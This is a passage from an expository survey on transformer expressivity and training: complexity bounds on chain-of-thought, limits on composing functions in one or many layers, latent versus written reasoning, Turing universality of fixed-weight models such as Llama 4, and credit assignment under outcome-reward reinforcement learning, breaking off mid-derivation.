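| About n | Every regular language and every linear-time problem, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Yes, if TC0 ≠ P |

Logarithmically many steps don't take a transformer beyond TC0, because so few different chains are possible. If each token is one bit, a chain of log₂ n tokens can take only n different forms. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that such transformers stay within L, and Li and colleagues tightened the bound to TC0. But for an input of a million bits, the circuit has to check about a million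 possible chains of 20 tokens, so a short chain can still save a great deal of hardware.

With about n written steps, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and stores only its current state, one of a fixed number. The transformer does this by writing the current state after each input symbol. Parity needs two states, and the shuffled cups need 120, one for each arrangement. The sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognize are called the regular languages.

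Imitating a Turing machine is harder, because the machine also reads and overwrites symbols on a tape that doesn't fit into the network. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all previous moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step. The machine's rule is a small lookup table, so most of the difficulty is in fetching the right earlier result, the job that He and colleagues assign to the function ψ. This suggests that routing can be the hard part of externalized composition even when each primitive is trivial.

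The constructions also need some idealized parts. Each attention head gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and none to the rest, whereas in real models every position gets some weight. No position can attend to itself. Each layer can normalize a chosen part of the activations, while ordinary layers normalize all of them together. The upper limits on what a transformer can compute in t steps don't depend on these details.

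Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different construction, in which each written token is the output of one gate in a circuit. The vector that marks a position in the text also stores which gate comes next and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward units apply AND, OR or NOT. A circuit with T gates takes about T written steps, so polynomially many steps are enough to compute any function in P/poly. The network needs only constant precision, but the dimension of its vectors must grow like log n, where n is the input length, and each input length may need a different network.

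This is a very pure case of the possibility reading of the selection-only claim, because three primitives are enough for every problem in P/poly if the network applies them in the right order to the right inputs. However, the weights contain the circuit's whole wiring diagram, so solving a new problem requires changing them. Whether one fixed network could handle every composition is a separate question. Li and colleagues also choose all the weights themselves, so their proof doesn't show that the primitives of an existing language model would be enough.

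A transformer with constant precision can't compute parity without written steps, because parity is provably outside AC0, but it can with n written steps. This separation doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. It is debatable how much it matters for real models. They do store numbers in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a model with constant precision can't spread its attention evenly over arbitrarily long text, and log precision has become the more common assumption.

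### Composing two functions in one layer

The results so far concern general computation. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied composition itself, and their bound doesn't rest on a conjecture. In their problem, the prompt first lists the values of a function g ("the mother of John is Helen"), then those of a function f ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for f(g(x)) ("what is the profession of John's mother?"). They proved that a single transformer layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

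H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of values that each head outputs, p is the number of bits in each value, and n is the number of entries in each function.

The proof uses a scenario with three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to work out f(g(x)). All three know x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other.

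1. Grace sends Xavier g(x). This is all he needs from her.
2. Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't tell which value of f Xavier will need. Her message has to cover all of them.
3. There are n^n possible functions f, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different functions lead to the same message.
4. Those two functions differ for some input z. If g(x) happens to be z, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.

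The same limit applies to an attention layer. At the question, each head outputs a weighted average over all tokens. The description of f contributes d sums to the numerator of this average and one to the denominator, each with p bits. With H heads, at most H(d + 1)p bits reach the question from f.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, H(d + 1)p is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048, and the bound applies once each function has more than about 5,300 entries. Peng and colleagues also proved that if f and g are random, the layer gets at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of the questions wrong, where R is the shortfall in bits, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. With 8,192 entries, this is about 13 percent. This guaranteed minimum stays below a third however large n becomes, so the theorem does not imply total failure.

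The layer has to start its lookup in f before it has found g(x). A written step removes this obstacle. Once the model has written "Helen", the next pass starts with Helen at the current position, and a single lookup finds her profession. Storing f in the weights instead of the prompt also removes the obstacle, because the part of the layer that follows attention can then apply f as soon as attention has found g(x). The theorem therefore applies to functions given in the prompt, not to the facts about John Lennon and Yoko Ono that a model learned in training.

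Peng and colleagues also showed that a single layer applying a function f repeatedly needs a number of written steps that grows at least like √(n/(Hdp)). However, the constant in their proof is so small that, for the layer above, f would need around 650 million entries before the bound required even one step.

### Composing many functions in many layers

With a second layer, the argument about Faye and Grace breaks down. The first layer can bring g(x) to the question, and the second can then look up f at g(x). Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found an argument that works for any fixed number of layers, again without relying on a conjecture. Their task is to compute

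i₁ = f₁(i₀), i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1})

The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, starting with f_L, then gives the starting value i₀, and ends with the extra arguments w₁ to w_{L−1}. In the models studied, as in nearly all current language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The positions that describe the functions therefore can't attend to the extra arguments, so the model can't compute at those positions which entries will matter.

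The proof treats each function as the private information of one player and each layer as one round of messages. Hdp limits the number of bits that can reach a player in a round. Chen and colleagues show, round by round, that many choices of the remaining functions still lead to the same messages. After L rounds, many versions of the last function f_L are still possible, and two of them give different answers. The result holds however powerful the feed-forward units are, because the proof allows them to compute any function.

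The result is that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in this way if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. Yet a transformer with L + 1 layers can do it with very few parameters, a number that grows only like a power of log n. So can a transformer with a single layer that writes L intermediate results. For this task, one more layer or a handful of written tokens makes an enormous difference to the size of network required, even though so few tokens don't take a transformer outside TC0.

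The formula can't be applied to real models. For L = 2, the exponent is 1/256, so with the layer size from before (Hdp = 65,536), the prompt would have to be about 10^1233 tokens long for the formula to apply. The order of the prompt also matters. If every position could attend to every other, the number of layers needed would grow only like log L.

### Must a deep model write down a two-step composition?

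None of these theorems implies that a transformer needs written steps to answer a two-hop question. The complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and the bound of Chen and colleagues applies only when the number of composed functions reaches the number of layers. Peng and colleagues caution that their results for multi-layer transformers apply only when a task's depth exceeds the logarithm of the prompt's length, and a two-hop question has a depth of two however long the prompt is.

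In Chen and colleagues' construction, a 32-layer network could compose 31 functions from its prompt in a single forward pass. The best model in Subramani's tests managed four or five hops. The two tasks differ, since Subramani's facts were in the weights, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that observed failures on two or three hops come from what training has put into the weights rather than from a limit on expressivity. This fits the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whose network failed at some two-hop questions until they either changed how it learned the facts or shared weights between its layers.

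The theory supports the text premise for long serial problems. In a standard transformer, a result can return to the first layer only as a written token. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a standard transformer that can follow the five cups through any number of shuffles must pass some of its computation through the text. The proof doesn't require the text to be readable or each token to hold the result of one recognizable skill.

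### Looping instead of writing

Other designs, such as looped transformers and Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), can return to the first layer without text. Coconut feeds the last activation vector back in as if it were the next token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses both designs together under the name "latent thought".

They represent a problem as a graph of operations, much like a circuit. A chain of thought does one operation at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the graph's size. Latent thought can do all the operations at the same level at once, so the number of iterations grows with the graph's depth. For the parity of 1011, it could compare the first two bits and the last two bits at the same time, getting 1 and 0, and then compare those results to get 1. This takes two iterations, whereas the chain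 of thought wrote four bits. For 1,024 bits, it would take 10 iterations instead of 1,024 written bits.

In Xu and Sato's constructions, the latent version is faster but needs more parameters. The written version needs only enough parameters for a single operation, while the latent version needs that number multiplied by the size of the graph. This difference is important for the question of mechanisms because text lets the network reuse one copy of a primitive, whereas the latent version needs room for many copies working in parallel.

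Xu and Sato also prove that latent thought is strictly more powerful than a chain of thought when each gets about (log n)^k steps, if the classes TCk and TC(k−1) differ. TCk is defined like TC0 except that the depth may grow like (log n)^k. Latent thought with that many iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCk, while a chain of thought with that many written steps stays within TC(k−1). The result also assumes log precision, and it allows activation vectors whose length grows polynomially with n and a different network for each n. According to earlier work that they cite, looped transformers can also reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations.

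Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained chain-of-thought models on the steps of explicit algorithms and looped models on the same tasks.

| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 0.8% with 4 iterations, 100% with 6 | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Finding whether two points in a graph connect | 95.8% with 4, 99.0% with 6 | 88.2% with 32, 100% with 64 |
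| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 43.7% with 2, 99.4% with 4 | 48.2% with 32, 82.5% with 64 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 86.2% with 6, 90.7% with 8 | 87.5% with 32, 94.8% with 64 |

An iteration of a looped transformer takes more computation than a written step, because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two take about as long on modern hardware, which can do the extra work in parallel. On two of the four tasks, chain of thought still reached the highest accuracy when it had enough steps.

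A model writing a chain of thought draws each token at random from its probabilities, whereas Xu and Sato define latent thought as deterministic between one output token and the next. In their analysis, a chain of thought can therefore carry out randomized algorithms that latent thought can't. For example, it can estimate how many settings of the variables make a logical formula true by writing down random samples and counting the successes. If some counting problems have good randomized approximations but no good deterministic ones, as theorists suspect, then a chain of thought can approximate answers that latent thought can't. The theorem would not cover a latent method that drew random numbers between iterations. This advantage of written steps has little to do with combining known skills, because computing g(f(x)) for two string functions requires no randomness.

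### Suitable weights and training

The weights in these proofs are usually designed by hand, so the proofs don't show that training would find them. Until recently, proofs about training with written steps covered only problems in TC0, such as parity, which a transformer could in principle solve without the steps.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved the first such result for a problem outside TC0, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of actions, and the model has to write the state after each action. They showed that a one-layer transformer with no information about token positions learns to do this when trained on written solutions to short problems by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors).

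They also found that how far the skill carries over to longer problems depends on the actions. In some problems, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with the turns of a six-position dial. After training on short problems of this kind, the network can solve much longer ones, up to length d^c for some constant c between 0 and 1, where d is the greatest length in their setup. With shuffled cups, many shuffles take a cup from the second place to the fourth, and the network can solve problems only a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

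The reason lies in attention, which the network uses at each step to find the latest state and the next action in the text so far. Training makes attention concentrate sharply on these two for the dial, but for the cups some attention still goes to other text, and that share grows with the length of the problem. The operation at each step is the same however long the problem is, so the network fails because it can't find the right inputs reliably enough. A defender of the selection-only claim could cite this as partial support, since the remedy is better routing and not a new operation.

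Huang and colleagues prove that further training can provide that remedy. The network solves problems of length 2^k, trains on its own written solutions, and can then solve problems of length 2^(k+1). The number of rounds it needs to reach the greatest length in the setup grows like log d. Both guarantees are for training on written solutions, in which every intermediate state is a target. They don't cover reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

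## Can one fixed set of weights carry out any composition?

The constructions showing that transformers can solve every problem in P use a different network for each problem. This is weaker than showing that one transformer can solve them all.

The possibility reading of the selection-only claim needs the stronger statement because the claim is about one model that is given many combinations. If one network computes g(f(x)) and another computes f(g(x)), it doesn't follow that a single model could compute both, or switch from one to the other, without new machinery. To show that it could, we need a single network whose primitives stay the same while the combinations change.

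In 1936 Alan Turing described a fixed, universal machine that can imitate any other machine after reading a description of it as part of its input. An ordinary computer likewise runs new software without new circuits. A transformer could do the same if its prompt served as the software.

### A prompt that works as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that this is possible. There is a transformer Γ such that, for every computable function φ, there is a prompt π_φ such that, for every input x,

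readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here tokenize turns the input into tokens, the dot joins two pieces of text, generate_Γ is everything the network writes until it stops, and readout extracts the answer. In the theorem, the network is fixed before the function φ and the prompt is fixed before the input x, so the weights can't depend on φ and the prompt can't depend on x.

This order rules out some trivial ways for the theorem to be true. A finite network can't store infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. Tokenize and readout can't do the hard part either, because their running time grows only in proportion to the lengths of the input and answer.

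The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B. Each tape is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a head that points to one cell. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: halt, move a head left, move it right, write 0, write 1, jump to another instruction if the cell holds 0, and jump if it holds 1. It stores each input bit in two cells, as 10 for 0 and 11 for 1, so that 00 can mean blank.

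A program that flips a single bit needs six instructions. The last two columns show the tokens the network writes as it runs the program.

| Instruction | Effect | Written if the input is 0 | Written if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move the head of tape A right | AR | AR |
| 1 | If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 4 | / | = + + + @ |
| 2 | Write 1 | A1 | |
| 3 | Halt | # | |
| 4 | Write 0 | | A0 |
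| 5 | Halt | | # |

If the input is 0, tape A starts as 10 with the head on the first cell, and the run goes like this:

1. The network writes AR. The head is now on the second cell, which holds 0.
2. Instruction 1 jumps only if the cell holds 1. The network writes a slash to record that it didn't jump.
3. It writes A1, and the tape becomes 11.
4. It writes the halting token and then the answer, 1, which is what 11 stands for.

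If the input is 1, the tape starts as 11 and the program jumps. The network writes an equals sign, one plus sign for each instruction it moves forward, and a closing mark. It then writes A0, so the tape becomes 10 and the answer is 0. Swapping "write 0" and "write 1" in the prompt gives a program that returns its input unchanged, and the same weights run this program.

The text never shows the tape itself. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the network has to add up the recorded moves to find each head, but attention computes averages, not sums. Qiu and colleagues get around this by having the network compute two averages over the first i tokens, s/i and 1/i, where s is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, and rescale the pair to length 1. The result is

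(s, 1) / √(s² + 1)

which no longer depends on i. Two points in the text give the same vector exactly when the head was on the same cell, so attention can use the match to find earlier steps. In a long text the vectors for different cells can be almost identical, and the network needs more bits to tell them apart. The number of bits grows like log(n + t), where n is the length of the input and t is the running time.

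If a Turing machine with two tapes takes t steps, the network's number of written steps is proportional to t. For a machine with more tapes, the network takes at most about t log t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks, one for each machine, take only about t steps in either case, so using one network for all machines increases the number of steps by at most a logarithmic factor. But the constants can be large. A two-tape machine with K working states becomes a program of 27K + 1 instructions, and a jump over 100 instructions takes 100 plus signs.

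This is close to an ideal case for the selection-only claim, because everything that distinguishes one composition from another is in the text. The network has a handful of primitives and one selection rule, which is to find the instruction that is due and carry it out.

### How fixed is the network?

The weights in this theorem never change, but the precision of the activations and the size of the context window both grow with the size of the problem. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a network is a family of models, one for each problem size, and that only a system with a fixed window and fixed precision corresponds to the models people use.

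*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes the need for precision to grow. The window has to grow only as fast as the memory the computation requires, and only the encoding of distances between tokens changes with it, following an explicit formula. This construction is slow because each step of the simulated machine takes a number of written steps proportional to its memory, s. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, a later paper by Li and Wang, reduces this number to s^c, where c can be arbitrarily close to zero if the network has enough heads and layers.

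A transformer with fixed weights is no longer universal if its encoding of positions must also stay fixed. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however many steps it writes. With finite precision, the usual encoding of positions eventually repeats, and small attention weights round to zero.

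Real systems also need some way to continue when the text outgrows the window. Cui and colleagues show that what a system can compute depends on how the program around the network handles this. If the system replaces old text with a summary of bounded length, it can recognize only regular languages, so it can't check the addition of arbitrarily long numbers. If it treats the text as a queue, reading from the front and adding one token at the back, it can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input. If it can add two tokens at a time, it is universal.

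These limits matter little for combining a few string functions, because the whole problem fits in the context window. But "any composition" can only mean any composition whose steps fit in the available text or memory.

### Llama 4 and the 1,857 rules

Qiu and colleagues chose their weights by hand. In January 2026, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans showed that an existing model, Meta's Llama 4, is computationally universal (*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*). They used a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

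An example adapted from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, shows how such rules can move a head. Let a capital letter mark the head's position, so that "aBc" has the head on b. Three rules are enough to move it left:

- Two small letters: add the first one to the end.
- A small letter and then a capital: add the first one as a capital.
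- A capital and then a small letter: add the first one as a small letter.

Starting from "aBc", the system reads "aB", adds "A" and deletes "a", which gives "BcA". It then reads "Bc", adds "b" and deletes "B", which gives "cAb". The letters are still in the same circular order, but the head has moved from b to a. Moving right is much harder, because a symbol's replacement can't depend directly on the symbol before it. In Schuurmans and colleagues' construction, moving the head one place right in a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, or 980,201 steps when n is 100.

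A Lag system with the right rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues used one with 2,027 rules and found a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all of them correctly. Google has since withdrawn that model, so nobody can now check the result. Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 4, whose weights are public, using a smaller system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Each rule maps a pair of symbols to one symbol, except for 14 that produce two.

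The prompt for Llama 4 lists every rule. An automated search found its wording by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, and with the model always choosing its most probable token, Llama 4 gave the right output for all 1,857 pairs. This finite check is enough to prove universality because each step depends only on the first two symbols, so a model that handles every pair correctly will also handle every sequence of steps correctly, however long.

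Unlike in an ordinary chain of thought, a program outside the model shows Llama 4 the rules and the next two symbols at each step, then adds the model's output to the end of the string. Llama 4 never sees the rest of the string and doesn't keep track of its position. It only has to find an entry in a list and copy the output. The result shows that a single primitive of this kind is enough for any computation when an outside program manages the string, but not that Llama 4 could run a long program reliably while reading its own growing text.

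### Universality before training

Lewandowski and colleagues also showed that the fixed weights don't need to be trained. They froze small networks with random weights, then trained a codebook, a pair of additional networks that translates each symbol of the Lag system into a vector for the frozen network and translates its output vectors back. They used no prompt. They tried three kinds of network, one of them based on attention, with 30 random starts each. With vectors of 64 numbers, training always produced a codebook that made the frozen network apply all 1,857 rules correctly.

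They conclude that training makes a model easier to program rather than giving it the ability to compute. People can instruct a trained model in English, but a network with random weights needs a specially constructed code.

An obvious objection is that the codebook helps apply the rules. The random weights are independent of the rules, so all information about the rules must come from the codebook, which was trained on every one of them. The codebook is easily large enough to hold this information. The outputs of 1,857 rules take about 15,000 bits uncompressed, and a codebook for 250 symbols (including one that marks the end of an output) consists of 16,000 numbers.

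The codebook can't apply a rule by itself, though, because it translates one symbol at a time and a rule's output depends on two. The frozen network has to combine them. It does this in an arbitrary way, and training finds codebook vectors for which that combination gives the right answer, so the rules come from the codebook.

Interpretability research has a similar problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers choose a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable through the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, even language models with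 random weights scored 100 percent on matching an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a simple, linear translation can exploit a neuron that plays no causal role in the network.

Lewandowski and colleagues have a stronger case in one respect, because their network and codebook together do run the Lag system. But in both cases, the more freedom the translation has, the less we can learn about the network from the translation's success.

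The prompts raise the same issue in a milder form. Llama 4's prompt contains all the rules, and Qiu and colleagues' prompt contains the whole program. This doesn't refute universality, since every universal computer needs a program from somewhere. Llama 4 also contributes much more than a random network does, because it can use a list of rules given as ordinary text. But the objection does show that universality belongs to the whole system of network, program and surrounding loop. Universality is therefore not evidence that the weights contain any particular skill or way of combining skills.

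### A network that learned to follow programs

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether training can produce a general ability to follow programs than hand-built or random networks, which don't show that it can. Xu, Yang and colleagues designed a small programming language, MicroPy, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to execute any MicroPy program in its prompt.

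Each step of an execution either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression by a fixed rule. For example, a conditional becomes its first branch if the condition is true and its second otherwise. Because the number of kinds of step is finite, the researchers generated random programs that covered them all, including rare situations. When the model finishes part of a computation, the surrounding software deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the result, so the text stays short.

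None of the training programs ran for more than 128 steps. The model was tested on 252 runs of human-written programs, for tasks such as adding and multiplying binary numbers or searching for values that make a logical formula true. The longest run took 7,552 steps. The model got every token right across all of the roughly 225,000 steps.

This is the most direct support so far for the possibility reading. With its weights fixed after training, the model carried out new combinations of steps, far longer than any in the training data. But Xu and colleagues trained the model only once, in a single fixed format, and didn't measure how it handles situations that their generator never produces. The model also learned by imitation, not from a reward for the final answer.

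### What universality says about reinforcement learning

If one set of weights can run every program, no composition by itself requires a model to acquire a new mechanism. When a model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning, that alone doesn't show that its weights contain a new operation. The exception is a problem whose steps don't fit into the available space, as with the macros that Abdulsalam and colleagues' network learned.

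The same generality makes universality useless as evidence for the descriptive reading. A random network is universal with a suitable codebook, and so is Llama 4 with a suitable prompt. A model might well be universal both before and after reinforcement learning, whether the training changed its selection rule, made its primitives more accurate or built new ones. Since universality can hold in all these cases, we can't use it to distinguish between them.

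Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use reinforcement learning to search for better prompts on their own, which makes them easier to program. This fits the selection-only claim, but it is an interpretation, and they didn't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. More accurate primitives would also make a model easier to program. Cui and colleagues note a similar limit of the theory as a whole, since Turing-completeness doesn't settle whether a model can acquire a solution or use it robustly.

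### Where does the program come from?

In the string problems of Yuan and colleagues, the prompt is a kind of program that names the functions and gives their order, while the weights encode what each function does. The selection rule then only has to follow instructions, as in MicroPy.

Most problems don't include the steps needed to solve them, so the weights have to determine which primitive comes next. Suppose a recipe for four people uses 300 grams of flour, and someone asks how much six people need. The question doesn't include the instruction to divide by four and then multiply by six. The model could write a plan and follow it, which would put the program into the text, but the weights would still have to produce the plan.

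In principle, one fixed set of weights could carry out any composition without containing anything about recipes. Li and Wang point out that a transformer could run Levin's universal search, a fixed procedure that tries all possible programs and gives longer ones less time. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, it is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with every bit of the program's length, so it can be enormous. A model that answers in a few hundred tokens must have a selection rule that already favours suitable steps.

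### Is a new selection rule a new mechanism?

Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a model such a rule. By one argument, the model has then acquired a new in-weight mechanism:

1. The prompt contains no program, so the weights determine which primitive comes next.
2. After training, the model chooses different primitives for the same text.
3. The weights therefore compute something that they didn't compute before.
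4. By definition, that makes it a new in-weight mechanism.

The argument is most persuasive when the primitives are very small. Suppose we removed a sorting program from the prompt of Qiu and colleagues' network, then trained the network to write the same steps whenever someone asks it to sort. Every step would still be one of the seven old instructions, so under a literal reading of the selection-only claim, only selection would have changed. Yet the weights would now contain a sorting algorithm, and it would be strange to deny that this is a new mechanism. With smaller primitives, the selection rule has to contain more of the algorithm, so it means less to say that training changed "only" selection.

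The reply is that training may only make the model more likely to use sequences of steps it already has. If a model takes the right steps in 1 percent of its attempts, its weights can already produce that sequence, and raising the figure to 90 percent may need no new computation. In Barzilai and colleagues' equation, training likewise changes only how much each existing candidate counts. On this view, step 3 of the argument treats a change of degree as a change of kind. How a reward could cause this shift is a separate question from whether the result counts as new.

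Finding a prompt that makes the original model behave like the trained one would not prove this reply's claim that the route was already there. If a model is universal, some prompt exists for every behaviour, because the prompt can contain a program for the model to follow. Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules of this Lag system when its prompt listed them, but that doesn't show that the model already contained the system.

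Limiting what the prompt may contain makes the test more informative. If one general sentence, such as "start with the innermost function and use each result as the next input", is enough for every problem, then the original model probably had nearly everything it needed. If the prompt has to spell out the steps for each kind of problem, the original model lacked something that training put into the weights. The disagreement is then about how much information the original model needs to match the trained one.

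Sutter and colleagues found something comparable in Pythia, a family of small language models. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough to match the algorithm perfectly. A yes-or-no test that allowed any translation would not have shown this change, because even the random models passed.

A short prompt still shows only what the model can do, not which components do it, but the comparison helps separate two outcomes that both count as changes in selection. Training could give a model one general rule for ordering steps and passing on results. That rule would work for every combination, including those absent from training, and the selection-only claim would be true in an interesting sense. Training could instead store a separate sequence of steps for each kind of problem. This would also leave the primitives unchanged, but it would add machinery to the weights for particular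 combinations, contrary to the selection-only claim.

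## How can a reward on the final answer teach which skill to use at each step?

In RLVR, the model gets one reward, after it finishes its answer. It may have made dozens of choices about what to do next, and a single pass or fail doesn't show which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

GRPO makes no attempt to judge individual steps. In a group of answers to the same problem, answer i gets the advantage

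Â_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in the answer gets this same number. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training pushes all of their tokens up or down accordingly. *InT* (2026), a paper on credit assignment, points out that this can reinforce steps that contributed nothing to a correct answer and suppress correct steps in an answer that went wrong later. A model that applies function A correctly and then botches function B becomes less likely to repeat both steps.

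Such errors can cancel out over many answers, because a useful step should appear more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Barzilai and colleagues turned this idea into an exact condition in their model, where training moves probability among fixed tasks.

### The task-advantage ratio

In that model, every answer has S steps, and the language model picks one of the fixed tasks at each step. For each problem, the training procedure samples answers until one passes the check, then makes the choices in that answer more likely. It discards the answers that fail, so it is closer to rejection fine-tuning repeated after every batch than to GRPO.

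Let A be the event that the model uses a particular task at a particular step. The task-advantage ratio is

ρ = P(pass | A) / P(pass | not A)

It compares the chance of a correct final answer when the model uses the task at that step with the chance when it does something else there. One update then changes the task's score, the number that determines its probability, by an expected amount of

η γ² × P(A | pass) × (1 − P(A)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

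- η is the learning rate, and γ is a constant for how strongly each task proposes its token. They set the overall size of the change.
- P(A | pass) is the share of passing answers that use the task at this step. Training learns only from passing answers, so a helpful task that rarely appears in them gains slowly.
- 1 − P(A) is the room left for improvement. It shrinks to zero as the model comes to use the task every time.
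- 1 − 1/ρ sets the direction. It is positive if using the task makes success more likely (ρ > 1) and negative if it makes success less likely (ρ < 1).

If answers that use the task never pass, ρ is zero and the expected change is −ηγ²P(A). In every case, the formula reduces to ηγ² × (P(A | pass) − P(A)), so a task gains if it is more common among passing answers than among all answers.

Suppose a problem has two steps, with two tasks to choose from at each step. The model starts by choosing at random. The right pair of tasks always passes, and any other pair passes 10 percent of the time by luck.

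1. If the first task is right, the second is right half the time. The chance of passing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
2. If the first task is wrong, the chance of passing is 0.10 whatever comes second.
3. The ratio for the right first task is 0.55/0.10 = 5.5.
4. Of all answers, 32.5 percent pass, and about 85 percent of those use the right first task. The expected change is therefore about 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, in units of ηγ².

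The wrong task loses the same amount. If ηγ² is 1, a single update raises the probability of the right first task from 50 to about 67 percent. The second step improves at the same rate, which makes a right first step more valuable and raises the ratio from 5.5 to about 7. Improvement at each step therefore helps the model learn the other, even without feedback on which step was right.

### How the advantage can vanish

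With ten steps, ten tasks at each, and the other rules unchanged, a right first task leads to a fully correct sequence only once in a billion attempts, because the other nine choices must also be right. The chance of passing is 0.1000000009 with the right first task and 0.1 without it, a ratio of about 1.000000009. The expected change falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 400 million times smaller than before. Sampling noise would hide it unless each batch held around 10¹⁷ passing answers.

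Hidden parities have the same difficulty. The model has to learn which bits of a string count towards the answer, and at each bit it either includes the bit or skips it. Any wrong selection of bits gives the right answer half the time. For d bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, Barzilai and colleagues prove that the right choice at a step makes a correct final answer only 1 + 1/2^(d−1) times as likely as the wrong choice does. With 20 bits, that is an advantage of about two in a million. Both operations are trivial and the model can express a suitable chain of thought, so the obstacle is learning which operation to use at each step. Barzilai and colleagues note that the same kind of problem becomes easy to learn when training also supervises the intermediate steps.

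In a different kind of problem, the right task keeps its advantage however many steps there are. Suppose that each wrong step multiplies the chance of passing by λ, because the model sometimes recovers from a mistake. If choices at different steps are independent, the ratio for the right task is 1/λ at every step. With λ = 0.5, the ratio is 2 whether the problem has two steps or ten. For ten steps with ten tasks each, the expected change is then about 0.08 instead of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Barzilai and colleagues think that most reasoning problems are like this, since language models often reach correct answers despite some bad steps. That is plausible, but they leave open whether the ratio can be measured in a real model. But if the model nearly always recovers, λ is close to 1 and the right task again has little advantage.

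The formula also leaves out the failed attempts before each update, because the procedure resamples until an answer passes. Suppose that in the ten-step problem only the right sequence ever passes. The ratio is then infinite and the expected change is 0.9, the largest in any of these examples. But a model that chooses at random would need about ten billion attempts to produce one passing answer. GRPO doesn't guarantee that a group will contain a passing answer. If every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

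### Convergence and the weak base model

The main theorem assumes that, at every step, the right task has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong task has a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the starting model and for every model at least as likely to choose the right task at each step. Let p₀ be the starting model's lowest probability of choosing the right task at any step, and let m be the smaller of p₀ and the tolerated failure rate ε. With high probability, the trained model then passes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time after a number of updates proportional to

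(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²

The number of updates therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially. The batch size in the proof must also grow like S², so the total number of passing answers grows like S⁴, which is still manageable for moderately long solutions. The dependence on p₀ may matter more in practice, because training can take more than a hundred times as many updates if the starting model chooses some necessary task 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

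A weak starting model can also send training in the wrong direction. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a problem in which the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice always passes. Writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never pass. If the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, then a first digit of 1 leads to success with probability p, and a first digit of 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is

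ρ = 2p / (1 − p)

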